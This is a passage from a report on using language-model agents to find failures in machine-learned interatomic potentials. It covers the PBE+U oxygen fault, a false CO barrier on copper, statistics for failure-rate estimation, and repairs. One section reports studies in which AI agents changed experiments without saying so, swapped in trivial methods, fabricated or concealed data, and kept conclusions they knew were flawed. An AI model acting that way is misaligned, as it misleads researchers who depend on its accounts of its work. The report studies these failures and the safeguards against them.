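The sum covers the d orbitals of every corrected atom, counted separately for each electron spin. The occupation λ runs from 0 for an empty orbital to 1 for a full one, and U sets the strength of the penalty, which is never negative. For nickel, U is 6.2 eV, so each half-filled orbital adds 3.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.78 eV.

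The correction improves the energies of oxides but works badly for pure metals, whose electrons really do spread out. The Materials Project therefore applies it only to oxides and fluorides that contain cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese, molybdenum, nickel, vanadium or tungsten, according to its *Hubbard U Values*. The U values come from fits to measured formation energies of oxides, and the documentation advises care when using them for anything but phase stability.

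The rule causes trouble when the metal and the oxygen start out separated. A clean nickel slab and an isolated oxygen atom each get a plain PBE energy, but in a cell that contains both, every nickel atom gets the correction, even if the oxygen is too far away to interact with it. *Better without U* (Warford, Thiemann and Csányi, 2026) demonstrates this with 72 chromium atoms and a distant oxygen molecule. Plain PBE gives −673 eV for the chromium, −9.9 eV for the oxygen and −683 eV for the two together, which matches their sum. The Materials Project's settings give the combined system a higher energy, although the physical system is the same. Across 25,094 structures calculated both ways, the correction raised the energy by an average of 2.5 eV per corrected atom.

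A potential trained on both PBE and PBE+U energies has to join two incompatible energy surfaces. Each atom's energy depends only on the atoms within a limited distance, so a nickel atom with no oxygen in range gets an energy close to PBE, and one with many oxygen neighbors gets an energy close to PBE+U. As an oxygen atom approaches clean nickel, the predicted energy rises from the PBE surface to the PBE+U surface, which creates a repulsive force that doesn't exist in either form of DFT.

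Warford and colleagues tested this explanation by moving fluorine toward a pure iron slab and toward iron oxide. The affected potentials were badly wrong for the slab, but all of them predicted a curve of the right shape for the oxide. The iron atoms in the oxide already had oxygen neighbors, so the potentials had made the switch before the fluorine approached. Larger datasets made the problem worse. OMat24 is more than 60 times the size of MPtrj, and a MACE model trained on it predicted that oxygen would not bind to any of the eight metals. Warford and colleagues link the severity to training structures that contain little oxygen, from which a model learns to predict a sharp rise in energy as soon as oxygen comes into range.

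### From five bad results to a grid of 112

The search began with 36 systems from *A benchmark database for adsorption bond energies to transition metal surfaces*, in which Wellendorff, Silbaugh and colleagues gathered experimental values they considered particularly accurate. MACE-MPA-0 had an average error of 1.21 eV against PBE on these systems. All the large errors were in the five systems that paired nickel or cobalt with oxygen.

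The Detective Agent wrote down three hypotheses: one about these five systems, one that carbon monoxide binds too strongly to noble metals, and one about weakly attached molecules on platinum. It chose the first and, before launching any probes, named mixed PBE and PBE+U data as the cause. The Materials Project's rule lists specific elements, so the agent could make sharp predictions about six other metals and about fluorine and sulfur.

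A Probe Agent then calculated the relative energy for all 112 combinations of 14 metals and 8 adsorbates. The rule covers 8 of the metals and 5 of the adsorbates, so it applies to 40 of the combinations. The agent also switched SevenNet-Omni from an output channel trained without the correction (MatPES) to one trained with it (MPA) and recorded how the predictions changed.

| Combinations | Number | Positive relative energy in MACE-MPA-0 | Average change in SevenNet-Omni after the switch |
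|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 40 | 27 | +4.8 eV |
| Rule does not apply | 72 | 0 | −0.02 eV |

The anomaly appeared on molybdenum and tungsten, which are not magnetic, so magnetism cannot be the whole cause. It also appeared with fluorine, so the problem is not specific to oxygen.

The 13 combinations inside the block with negative values may still be wrong, because zero is a crude threshold. A prediction of −1 eV would pass even if the correct value were −5 eV, an error of 4 eV.

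The channel switch is the best evidence about the cause. Kim, You and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) that SevenNet-Omni's channels share most of their parameters and that training penalizes large differences between the channels. Switching channels therefore changes the reference data but leaves most of the network unchanged. The two datasets differ in other ways, including how many distorted structures they contain, but those differences seem unlikely to shift energies by 4.8 eV where the rule applies and hardly at all elsewhere.

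However, the switch shows what happens in SevenNet-Omni, so it supports the diagnosis of MACE-MPA-0 only by analogy. Warford and colleagues have closer evidence from another MACE model. They trained versions of it on the same structures with differently adjusted energies, and the predicted oxygen binding changed almost in proportion to the adjustments.

Training on mixed data does not always produce the fault. Kim and colleagues found that UMA and DPA, two potentials also trained on affected datasets, stayed accurate for adsorption on cobalt and nickel. Both keep track of which dataset each training structure came from, but that alone does not explain their accuracy, because SevenNet-Omni does the same and its MPA channel fails. Kim and colleagues do not determine the reason.

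### What the oxygen error would do to a simulation

Methanation turns carbon monoxide and hydrogen into methane and water, and nickel is a common catalyst for it. A Probe Agent calculated the energies of a ten-step version of the reaction. Five of the steps involve adsorbates that contain oxygen, and MACE-MPA-0's energies for four of those steps were off by 2.4 to 5.1 eV. At 600 kelvin, an error of 2.4 eV changes the predicted equilibrium ratio of two states by a factor of about 10²⁰. The model also made qualitatively wrong predictions about when nickel oxidizes and how much carbon monoxide covers it under operating conditions.

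A short simulation with few molecules on the surface looked the same as the committee's, so a user who relied on that kind of test would have seen nothing wrong.

The fault also affects solids in contact. When Warford and colleagues used MACE-MPA-0 to relax nickel joined to nickel oxide, the two halves moved apart. Iron and iron oxide also separated. Palladium and aluminum, which the rule does not cover, stayed attached to their oxides. Corrosion simulations that use this potential would get the basic behavior wrong.

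Matbench Discovery is poorly suited to detecting the error. It tests models on ordinary crystals, and *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) notes that the benchmark's test set largely follows the Materials Project's settings. A model that has learned the jump between the two energy scales therefore agrees with the benchmark's data. The same paper calls the resulting discontinuities "undesirable by construction".

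### Whether the agent discovered or remembered the fault

This was a rediscovery. Kim and colleagues had described the error on cobalt and nickel in October 2025 and traced it to the U correction. Warford and colleagues published a much fuller account in January 2026. The agents in this run used Claude Opus 5, and both papers were public before its training data ended in May 2026, the date given on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page.

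Okuno and colleagues found no sign in the inputs or logs that anyone had told the agents about the problem or that the agents had looked it up. They acknowledge that it may have been in the language model's pretraining data. Pretraining on the papers could explain why the Detective Agent named the right cause before any probe had run. But a chemist who knew the Materials Project's rule might also have guessed the cause from the five errors, so the early diagnosis doesn't establish whether the agent relied on the papers.

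Running the agents on an older language model would be a better test. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 end in August 2025, before either paper appeared. If the agents found the same fault using that model, they could not have remembered it from these papers. If they missed it, the result would be harder to interpret, because the older model is also less capable.

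The human expert decided that the literature had already settled the question and did not run the 11 DFT calculations that the agent had prepared. Warford and colleagues had calculated oxygen adsorption on 54 elemental surfaces with PBE and found that MACE-MPA-0 predicted binding that was too weak on all eight metals. This strongly supports the oxygen results, but it is weaker evidence of the exact size of the errors for the other adsorbates in the grid or for the steps of methanation.

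The agents' own contribution was therefore to map the fault across more adsorbates and estimate its effect on a catalytic reaction. The run shows that they can turn a few benchmark errors into a specific explanation and test it well, but it is weak evidence that they can find an unknown fault.

### Carbon monoxide leaving copper

The copper barrier is better evidence that the agent found something new, because Okuno and colleagues cite no earlier report of it. One of the early prototype's eight probes found it. Copper is not among the eight metals that receive the U correction, so the mixed-data explanation does not directly apply, and the cause is still unknown.

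The benchmark missed the barrier because it scores only the molecule's resting position, where MACE-MPA-0 is within 0.04 eV of experiment. The Probe Agent instead lifted the molecule straight up without letting it change shape. About 1.25 Å above the resting position, the energy rose to 0.22 eV above that of the separated molecule and surface. It then fell into a second, shallow well at about 2.75 Å before leveling off. The three potentials on the committee (Orb-v3, SevenNet and Matlantis-PFP) never predicted an energy above that of the separated state.

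Lifting a molecule rigidly can create an artificial barrier, because a real molecule can tilt or slide sideways to avoid a high-energy position. The human reviewers checked for this with the nudged elastic band method, which places a row of copies of the system, called images, between the starting and final states and connects neighboring images with imaginary springs. Each image then relaxes toward lower energy, moving perpendicular to the path, while the springs keep the images from bunching up in low-energy regions. A variant called the climbing image method pushes the highest-energy image up along the path until it reaches the top of the barrier.

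| Calculation | Starting position | Highest point in MACE-MPA-0 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lift | On top of an atom | 0.22 eV | No barrier in the three committee models |
| Elastic band, 11 images | On top of an atom | 0.188 eV | No barrier in the committee; UMA 0.063 eV, MatterSim 0.053 eV |
| Elastic band, 25 images | Hollow between atoms | 0.208 eV | DFT on the same images: 0.022 eV |

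All heights are relative to the separated state. Letting the molecule move freely lowered the barrier only slightly, so the barrier was not an artifact of lifting the molecule rigidly.

For the DFT check, the researchers ran PBE on each of the 25 images along MACE-MPA-0's path. They did not optimize a separate path in DFT, but doing so could only have lowered the barrier or left it unchanged, apart from small errors due to the spacing of the images. The true PBE barrier is therefore at most about 0.02 eV, roughly a tenth of what MACE-MPA-0 predicts.

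Matlantis-PFP served as a control. The researchers used it to find a separate 25-image path and ran DFT on those images too. The energy did not rise above that of the separated state in either calculation, so the method does not produce barriers in every model. The comparison is slightly uneven because each path started from the most stable position under its own potential, which was a hollow for MACE-MPA-0 and the top of an atom for Matlantis-PFP. The 11-image calculation used the same starting position for all six potentials, and MACE-MPA-0 still had by far the highest barrier.

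PBE is known to predict that carbon monoxide binds in the hollows of a copper surface, whereas experiments find the molecule on top of an atom. The check therefore shows that MACE-MPA-0 fails to reproduce PBE, the method that supplied its training data, but it doesn't by itself show that the real surface has no barrier.

The fault may extend to palladium. MACE-MPA-0 also predicted barriers for nitric oxide leaving two palladium surfaces (0.117 and 0.095 eV), but the researchers ran DFT only for copper, so these results show only that the models disagree. On platinum, MACE-MPA-0 predicted a barrier of 0.031 eV, lower than Orb-v3's, and it predicted no barrier for carbon monoxide on ruthenium or iridium.

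The prototype did not measure the practical effect. A false barrier between two correct endpoints does not change the equilibrium amount of carbon monoxide on the surface, which depends only on the endpoints. But molecules leave too slowly, and at room temperature most of those that arrive would bounce off when they should stick. The false barrier would therefore affect a study of how fast a catalyst works, but not a ranking of surfaces by binding strength.

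### Attraction between distant atoms

In the remaining case, the target was SevenNet-Omni and the committee was Matlantis-PFP, MACE-MPA-0, UMA and Orb-v3. The run started from the atom-pair tests in *MLIP Arena*. Because reliable reference energies for such pairs are hard to calculate, those tests check each model's own energy curve, for example whether it is smooth and whether the forces match the energy. A smooth curve can therefore score well even if it holds atoms together over too great a distance.

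The agents found such curves for pairs of chromium, molybdenum, tungsten and antimony atoms. At a separation of 4.5 Å, well beyond the normal bond length, SevenNet-Omni still predicted 17% of the maximum binding energy for antimony, 11% for molybdenum and 9% for tungsten. The committee's models predicted at most 4%. This comparison leaves out the notoriously difficult chromium pair. The excess appeared in all three output channels the agents tried, whereas the oxygen fault depended on the channel.

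For antimony, the leftover attraction is 0.73 eV, or about seven times k_B T at 1,200 kelvin. If the true attraction were zero, the model would overestimate how often two atoms meet at this distance by a factor of about 1,000 at that temperature. This could distort predictions of how a hot vapor forms pairs or begins to condense. Inside a solid, the excess shrank to within the ordinary spread between models, and the total energy in simulations did not drift. SevenNet-Omni's users mostly simulate solids, surfaces and molecules, so few are likely to notice the error.

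Nobody has confirmed that it is an error. The evidence comes from the committee of models, which has a mixed record on atom pairs. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) found that earlier versions of UMA gave poor curves for pairs, with many false minima. Orb-v3 predicted repulsion between antimony atoms at medium range, which the agents recorded as a possible fault in Orb-v3. These models agree that the attraction should be weak, which suggests an error, but they may all cut off the attraction at too short a distance.

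The researchers have set aside the 32 PBE calculations the agent proposed. If these converged to the right electronic state, they could still show whether SevenNet-Omni reproduces PBE for these pairs. They would not settle whether the attraction is real, but they would distinguish a learning failure from a disagreement among models.

### How the findings compare

| | Oxygen and fluorine on metals | Carbon monoxide on copper | Distant atom pairs |
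|---|---|---|---|
| Previously reported | Yes, by Kim and colleagues and by Warford and colleagues | No known report | No known report |
| DFT evidence | Earlier work on oxygen; none from this run | 25 images on each of two paths | None |
| Likely cause | Mixed PBE and PBE+U data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Size of the effect | Several eV | About 0.2 eV | 0.73 eV for antimony at 4.5 Å |
| Where it matters | Catalysis, oxidation, metal–oxide contacts | Rates of adsorption and desorption | Thin, hot gases |

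The most consequential of the three findings was already known, and the confirmed new one is narrower. The antimony finding was new and carefully limited, but it has been neither confirmed nor refuted. None of the three would directly change many decisions in a screening campaign that ranks bulk crystals. They would matter later, when researchers simulate how a chosen material behaves at its surface or in contact with a gas.

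### The developer's own model as a judge

Matlantis-PFP, a commercial interatomic potential from the company that built MLIP Detective, was one of the committee models in every case and the control for the copper barrier. The targets were models that compete with it. In August 2026, Charoenphakdee, who co-wrote *MLIP Detective*, promoted version 9 of Matlantis-PFP as unbeaten in head-to-head comparisons on *MLIP Arena*, including against MACE-MPA-0.

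The arrangement does little to weaken the two findings about MACE-MPA-0. The DFT result for copper compares MACE-MPA-0 with PBE on its own path, so it does not depend on Matlantis-PFP. Researchers with the opposite interest support the finding of an oxygen fault. Csányi helped develop the MACE models, and Kim and colleagues reported the same error in a channel of their own SevenNet-Omni. The atom-pair finding depends more on the committee, although the other three members also showed weaker attraction than the target.

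All three searches took place where Matlantis-PFP was likely to do well, so the comparison does not show that it is more reliable in general. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's training data include adsorbed molecules and about 100 million structures from OC20, a public catalysis dataset. The model also assigns data calculated under different DFT settings to separate modes, which should help it avoid the oxygen fault. Preferred Networks reports that version 9 ranks first on *MLIP Arena*'s test of atom pairs. MACE-MPA-0 learned from crystals, so training data partly explain why Matlantis-PFP gave a smooth result on copper. But Orb-v3 also learned from crystals and showed no barrier there, so training data cannot be the whole explanation.

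None of the published runs targeted Matlantis-PFP. Among the committee models, the published results include a recorded anomaly for Orb-v3 but none for Matlantis-PFP. This is weak evidence that Matlantis-PFP lacks such failures, because the probes focused on regions where another model had already looked suspicious. An outside group could run the same search with Matlantis-PFP as the target and a committee of open models, starting from a benchmark on which Matlantis-PFP does badly.

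## How much confidence a search gives: false alarms and missed failures

The copper barrier proves that MACE-MPA-0 has at least one serious fault. It doesn't show how often the potential fails in ordinary use, because the agents looked where failure seemed likely, and it doesn't show how many faults they missed.

### From a search to a failure rate

Suppose a screening pool contains 1,000 candidates, 100 of which include a rare-earth element. A potential fails on 40 of those 100 and on 18 of the other 900, so its true failure rate is 5.8%. A search that targets rare earths spends half of its 100 tests on them. On average, it finds 20 failures among the rare-earth candidates and one among the others. Reporting 21 failures in 100 tests as the failure rate for the whole pool would overstate that rate almost fourfold.

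The remedy is to weight each test by the number of candidates it represents. Each rare-earth test represents 2 candidates and each of the others represents 18:

(20 × 2 + 1 × 18) / 1,000 = 5.8%

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied this idea to searches that choose one test at a time and adjust after each result. They used LURE, an estimator that Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had developed for active learning:

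R = (1/M) · Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests, and L_m is 1 if test m finds a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The search picked the candidate for test m from those remaining with probability q_m. A candidate gets a weight below 1 if the search was more likely to pick it than random choice would have been.

In a small example, the pool has three materials, the potential fails on A and passes on B and C, and the search can run two tests. The search picks A first with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. It keeps the same proportions for the second pick.

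| Outcome | Probability | Uncorrected rate | Weight on A | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comes up first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/12 |
| A comes up second | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| A never comes up | 1/6 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Average | | 5/12 | | 1/3 |

The LURE average equals the true rate of 1/3, although no single run gives that value. How far a run's estimate is from the true rate depends on how well the search predicts where the errors are. On image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the easier datasets and about half as many for a harder one. But in one experiment, choosing images by the classifier's own uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, and using a random forest, a quite different kind of model, to choose them worked best.

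Potentials can also be wrong when their estimated uncertainty is low, as the tests on stretched diamond showed. A search guided by uncertainty would give such a case a very small chance of selection, q, and if the case were selected, its huge weight would dominate the estimate. Kossen and colleagues limited this problem by giving every candidate a minimum chance of selection.

None of this can turn a language-model agent's findings into a failure rate. The formula needs a fixed pool and a known probability for every pick, and an agent that invents its own tests has neither. Okuno and colleagues accept this because they aim to discover failure modes, not estimate an average. Anyone who wants a failure rate needs a separate random sample of the materials they plan to screen.

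Selection also inflates the apparent size of errors. The researchers chose carbon monoxide on copper for the DFT check because MACE-MPA-0 predicted its highest barrier there. Across the six similar systems they examined, the median predicted barrier was about 0.06 eV, so the confirmed error of nearly 0.2 eV is a worst case.

### Estimating the rate and finding failures together

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind, uses one statistical model, a Gaussian process, for both goals. The Gaussian process predicts a score for every test question, along with an uncertainty. It learns from other AI models' results which questions the same models tend to fail.

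To estimate the failure rate, ProEval picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty of the overall average. To find failures, it considers only questions x that satisfy

μ(x) + β·σ(x) ≥ λ

where μ is the predicted error score, σ is its uncertainty, λ is the threshold for failure and β sets how cautious the search is. Among those questions it picks the most uncertain one. The estimated rate averages the predictions for all questions, including those the method never asked, so it needs no LURE weights. It does need the predictions to be good.

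The table gives the average error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after testing 1% of the questions.

| Test set | Random questions, simple average | Random questions, with other models' results | Chosen questions, with other models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Implicit reasoning (StrategyQA) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
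| Law (part of MMLU) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Conversation safety (DICES) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

On StrategyQA, most of the improvement came from the other models' results. Choosing the questions mattered more on law and made no difference on conversation safety. Overall, Huang and colleagues report that competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many samples to get an estimate accurate to within one percentage point. But results from dissimilar models can raise the error by up to a factor of 100, so ProEval gives no estimate when it has data from fewer than three similar models.

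It also found failures faster. On school mathematics, 30% of its picks from a fixed set were failures, compared with 7% of random picks. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions modeled on examples. The failure rate was 27.7% when ProEval chose the examples and 6.3% when they were chosen at random and the instructions had the same structure, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the skill of the question writer.

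Huang and colleagues tested only language models and models that also take images as input. Matbench Discovery could supply the same kind of history for potentials, because it scores dozens of them on the same crystals. That history would help least with a fault that no earlier potential had.

### What an empty search proves

If a share p of random tests would reveal a fault, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

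(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of tests that reveal the fault | 50 tests | 200 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, if n tests find no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 tests that limit is 1.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one. A fault that affects 0.1% of a pool of 100,000 materials still affects 100 of them, and a campaign could select many of those if the potential underestimates their energies.

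The p in the formula is the share of tests that reveal the fault, which can be much smaller than the share of materials affected. If a fault affects 5% of materials but only one in ten tests on those materials exposes it, p is 0.5%, and 200 tests have a 37% chance of missing it. For the copper barrier, p is zero if the tests score only the molecule's resting position, so no number of them would find it.

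### The coverage claim in *Proof-Carrying Materials*

*Proof-Carrying Materials* claims that 200 queries have less than a 0.003 chance of missing a failure mode that affects at least 5% of materials. The adversaries' queries were not independent random tests, so this bound may not apply to them. If they had been, the claim would be cautious, since 114 queries would be enough.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 200 queries returned only five distinct materials. Even a random sample of five would have a 77% chance of missing a failure mode that affects 5% of materials. The heuristic adversary reached at most 89 distinct materials (61 failures and up to 28 passes). A random sample of that size would have about a 1% chance of missing the same mode, more than three times the claimed limit. An adaptive search concentrates on regions where it has already found failures, so its chance of missing a mode elsewhere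 could be much higher.

The random adversary doesn't satisfy the assumption either, because its lookup rarely returns materials from crowded regions. If a family contained 5% of the materials but was the nearest match for only 0.1% of the feature space, 200 queries would miss it 82% of the time. Even when a query hits a new failure mode, the hit is hard to recognize as new, because 93.2% of the benchmark's materials break the limits and it looks like any other failure.

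Basu and Chakraborty then write their final bounds into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof assumes, as an axiom, that the potential stays within the error limits for every material inside the bounds. The safety claim follows from that axiom, but the proof adds no evidence that the axiom is true. Judging by the paper's own figures, it appears to be false. In a test on 5,000 materials, 97 fell inside the bounds, with a "precision" of 7.2%. If precision means the share that met the limits, as seems likely from the numbers, only seven of the 97 did. That share is hardly higher than the 6.8% for all the benchmark's materials. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their proofs check the reasoning and not the physics.

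### Faulty tests and chance outliers

A search can also report failures that don't exist, often because the test is wrong. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each benchmark task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software environment. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another task asked for chemical structures in a text notation, but the scoring script looked for drug names, so a correct answer would fail.

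On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five language models together identified 20 of the 24 problems that experts had found, for under $15. The false-alarm rate is harder to establish because, as Tu and colleagues note, the experts' list may be incomplete, so an extra finding could be a false alarm or a real problem that the experts missed. A similar audit could compare a Probe Agent's brief with its script and DFT input files before an expert spends time on them.

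A badly chosen threshold can also cause false alarms. DFT itself showed a tiny rise for carbon monoxide leaving copper, so a rule that counted every rise as a false barrier would mark DFT as wrong too.

Testing many hypotheses creates false alarms even when every test is sound. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, gives a clear example. Agents searched 12 stretches of X-ray data for a time lag between two measures of polarization, and one stretch gave p = 0.0060. The chance of at least one result that extreme among 12 is

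1 − (1 − 0.0060)¹² ≈ 0.07

so the agents reported a candidate and not a detection.

A potential gives practically the same answer every time, so there is usually no p-value to correct. Chance still affects which model looks odd. If a target and three committee models are equally good, the target will be the most extreme of the four in about a quarter of tests. Over eight unrelated tests, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so one odd result from a broad search is weak evidence. The oxygen pattern is much stronger evidence, because the anomaly appeared only where the agent had predicted it would.

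### Errors that committee members share

Adding models to a committee helps less when they make the same mistakes. If M models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. Four potentials with ρ = 0.7 are worth about 1.3. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of them would be worth no more than 1.4.

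When the committee's members share an error, the search misses a failure if the target model makes the same error and raises a false alarm if the target is right. The antimony pairs could still be false alarms of this kind.

Huang and colleagues measured the first effect on a small scale by checking 80 of the question-answer pairs that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the test. Eight of the reference answers were wrong. On five of those questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the test recorded a pass.

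Before choosing a committee, developers can estimate ρ by comparing the potentials' errors on materials that have DFT results. The estimate will be least reliable for unusual chemistries, where every potential may lack training data.

### How reliable agents are as investigators

The agent running the search can also introduce errors. *Beyond Execution* examined 30 attempts to reproduce published machine-learning experiments and found at least one shortcut or fault in 17 of them. Sixteen runs stopped before completing the experiment. In six runs, the agent changed the experiment without reporting it, for instance by cutting the amount of training. In five, it replaced the method under study with a trivial one. In one of these five, a text generator failed to compile, so the agent substituted an exact-match lookup that produced matching scores.

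Agents could take similar shortcuts when simulating atoms. If a calculation is slow, an agent could use a smaller cell or a looser convergence limit and create an anomaly that the full calculation would not show. *Beyond Execution* also reports four runs in which the code worked but the experiment was so small that it reversed the original conclusion.

Zhou cites two further studies. In one, Yang and colleagues gave seven language models tasks with missing or inadequate data and forbade them to report failure. The models made up data in 57.1% of runs and concealed it in 20.6%. The other study analyzed 800 agent runs on tasks from published papers. The most common problem, found in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent noticed a flaw in its work but still reported its original conclusion. This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's review of its own work.

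### Safeguards with measured effects

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, letting agents report failure cut the share of runs with undisclosed made-up data from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still made up data in 55.6% of runs, but they usually disclosed it. A failure search should likewise accept "nothing found" as a successful outcome, or the agent will be under pressure to report something even without good evidence of a failure.

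Zhou planted 65 defects in analysis software, and 47 passed the automatic checks. A language model from a different company than the model that usually wrote the code then reviewed the changes and caught 46 of those 47. This result may overstate the reviewer's ability, because 11 of the planted defects came from objections raised in earlier reviews.

The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. At these rates, if one change in ten were defective, only about 16% of its rejections would catch a real defect. Most of the other objections still named real weaknesses, usually in the tests. Seven other models that Zhou tried as reviewers made fewer false rejections but also caught fewer defects. The right balance for a failure search depends on whether wasted expert time or a missed fault does more harm.

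*Beyond Execution* compared three kinds of check by removing each in turn. The full system had an average quality score of 44.2. Removing the check on whether the code and logs matched the experiment's purpose lowered the score by 5.5 points. Removing the check on code structure lowered it by 1.6 points, and removing the check on the final numbers lowered it by 0.7. The score measures general quality, so it only indirectly reflects how many shortcuts each check caught. The result still fits the other evidence, because a shortcut can easily produce a plausible number.

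Similarly, tracing every number to its source can rule out invented numbers but can't rule out a systematic error. Zhou's software accepts a number in a report only if it appears in a recorded output or in the original request, or if the report says where in a paper it came from. When the agents reproduced a published X-ray study, all 14 of their values agreed with the originals within the stated tolerance. But all ten values for the degree of polarization were too low, and the agents didn't find out why.

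### The missing comparison

Nobody has compared a language-model agent with other ways of finding a potential's failures using the same resources. *Proof-Carrying Materials* compared language models with Sobol sampling, but the language models could only propose numbers, so the comparison didn't test an agent. The closest figure to a success rate for MLIP Detective comes from its prototype, in which one of eight probes led to a failure that DFT confirmed. If the probes are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.3% to 53%.

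A fair comparison would give each method the same target, committee, simulation tools and DFT budget. It would need at least four competitors besides the full agent system:

- random choice from a large set of valid test protocols
- a fixed checklist, such as the physical-law probes plus standard scans of molecules leaving surfaces
- a human expert with the same tools
- the same language model without the special rules and memory

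Experts should judge all the reports in the same format, without knowing which method produced each one. The total cost should include language-model fees, computing and the experts' time.

The main result of the comparison should be the number of distinct confirmed failures per expert hour. Suppose an agent writes ten reports that each take four hours to check, and three are confirmed. That is 0.075 confirmed failures per hour. If a checklist produces four reports that each take two hours to check, and one is confirmed, the rate is 0.125. The checklist makes better use of the experts' time even though the agent finds more failures. The comparison should also record how serious each failure is, since a checklist might find only minor ones.

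Agents' results vary from run to run. In Zhou's software tests, one model completed its task in 7 of 10 attempts and another in 5 of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 40 runs of each method to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At four hours per report, that could take 160 expert hours per method.

Planted faults would let researchers run the study with few expert verdicts and little new DFT, because they would know the answers in advance. They could retrain a good potential on deliberately altered energies for one family of materials and count how often each method finds the fault. The agent could not have read about the fault during training. Researchers could also measure how many faults each method misses, which they cannot do with natural failures because nobody has a complete list of them. Planted faults may be easier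 to find than natural ones, however, so the study should include some runs on unaltered potentials. Researchers should also publish every run that found nothing.

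## Correcting the model after a failure is found

The right way to repair a potential after a confirmed failure depends on what caused the failure. The cause may be the energies the potential learned from, gaps in its training data, its architecture, or the settings of the calculation that exposed the failure. Repairing the wrong part can waste many DFT calculations and even make the error worse.

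### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation settings | The anomaly shrinks with a larger cell, finer steps or higher numerical precision | Change the settings |
| Training energies | Recalculating training structures with one consistent method changes their energies | Correct or replace the energies |
| Missing data | Training on a few new structures reduces the error on others of the same kind | Add more such structures |
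| Architecture | The potential breaks an exact law that other designs guarantee | Build the law into the design |

Changing the settings is the quickest test because it needs no DFT or retraining. Hänseroth and Dreßler measured the effect on the Lennard-Jones potential, whose forces match its energy exactly. With the coarse steps that single-precision models need, they found a false mismatch of 6 × 10⁻⁴ eV/Å on silicon. Double precision and finer steps made the mismatch about 180 times smaller. Even the larger value barely affects the score, but this kind of numerical error could explain a subtle anomaly.

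Users can also work around some faults without retraining. If a potential predicts a shear stress that mirror symmetry forbids, they can evaluate both the crystal and its mirror image and average the two stresses. This removes the forbidden stress, apart from rounding error, and doubles the computation.

The cause of MACE-MPA-0's false barrier for carbon monoxide on copper is still unknown. DFT energies already exist for 25 arrangements along the path, so developers could fine-tune the potential by continuing its training on some of them. If the barrier then also disappeared along a different path, missing data would be the likely cause.

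### Correcting the training energies

MACE-MPA-0's error for oxygen on metals comes from training data that mix PBE and PBE+U energies, so the repair has to put the energies on one scale. Warford and colleagues did this by adding a constant for each atom of an affected metal:

E_shifted = E_raw + Σ n_M · ΔE_M

Here n_M is the number of atoms of metal M in a PBE+U structure, and ΔE_M is that metal's constant. The constants were fitted to structures that had energies from both methods. The average gap between the methods fell from 0.46 to 0.014 eV per atom.

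The Materials Project already used a correction scheme, but its developers had fitted it to measured formation energies to make phase diagrams accurate. It brings the overall average gap close to zero but leaves one of 0.49 eV per atom for structures containing molybdenum, which the new constants reduce to less than 0.01 eV per atom. When Warford and colleagues trained otherwise identical MACE models on the two sets of corrected energies, the new constants more than halved the error in oxygen binding.

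Correcting the energies by a constant per atom only partly repairs the model. The PBE+U penalty depends on how full each orbital is, which a constant cannot capture. A constant also has no slope, so it leaves the PBE+U forces in the training data unchanged. The repaired model still predicted an energy barrier for oxygen approaching manganese.

Replacing the energies worked better. MACE-OMAT-0, the model trained on OMat24, was the worst-affected MACE model. After fine-tuning on MatPES, which leaves out the U correction, it was the most accurate of the tested models on the eight affected metals. MatPES has about 0.4% as many structures as OMat24.

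Adding consistent data may not correct the model if the mixed energies stay in the training set. SevenNet-Omni was also trained on OC20, which includes oxygen on cobalt and nickel calculated without the correction, but two of its channels still failed on those metals. Kim and colleagues suggest that the much larger affected datasets dominated the training.

SevenNet-Omni has separate channels, so users can avoid the conflict without retraining. The MatPES channel gave a realistic energy curve for oxygen approaching cobalt. In the tests by Okuno and colleagues, its energies for the affected combinations were several eV lower than the MPA channel's.

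The user has to know which channel suits the task, and some tasks have no ideal channel. For example, a metal in contact with its own oxide needs plain PBE for the metal and PBE+U for the oxide.

### Filling gaps in the training data

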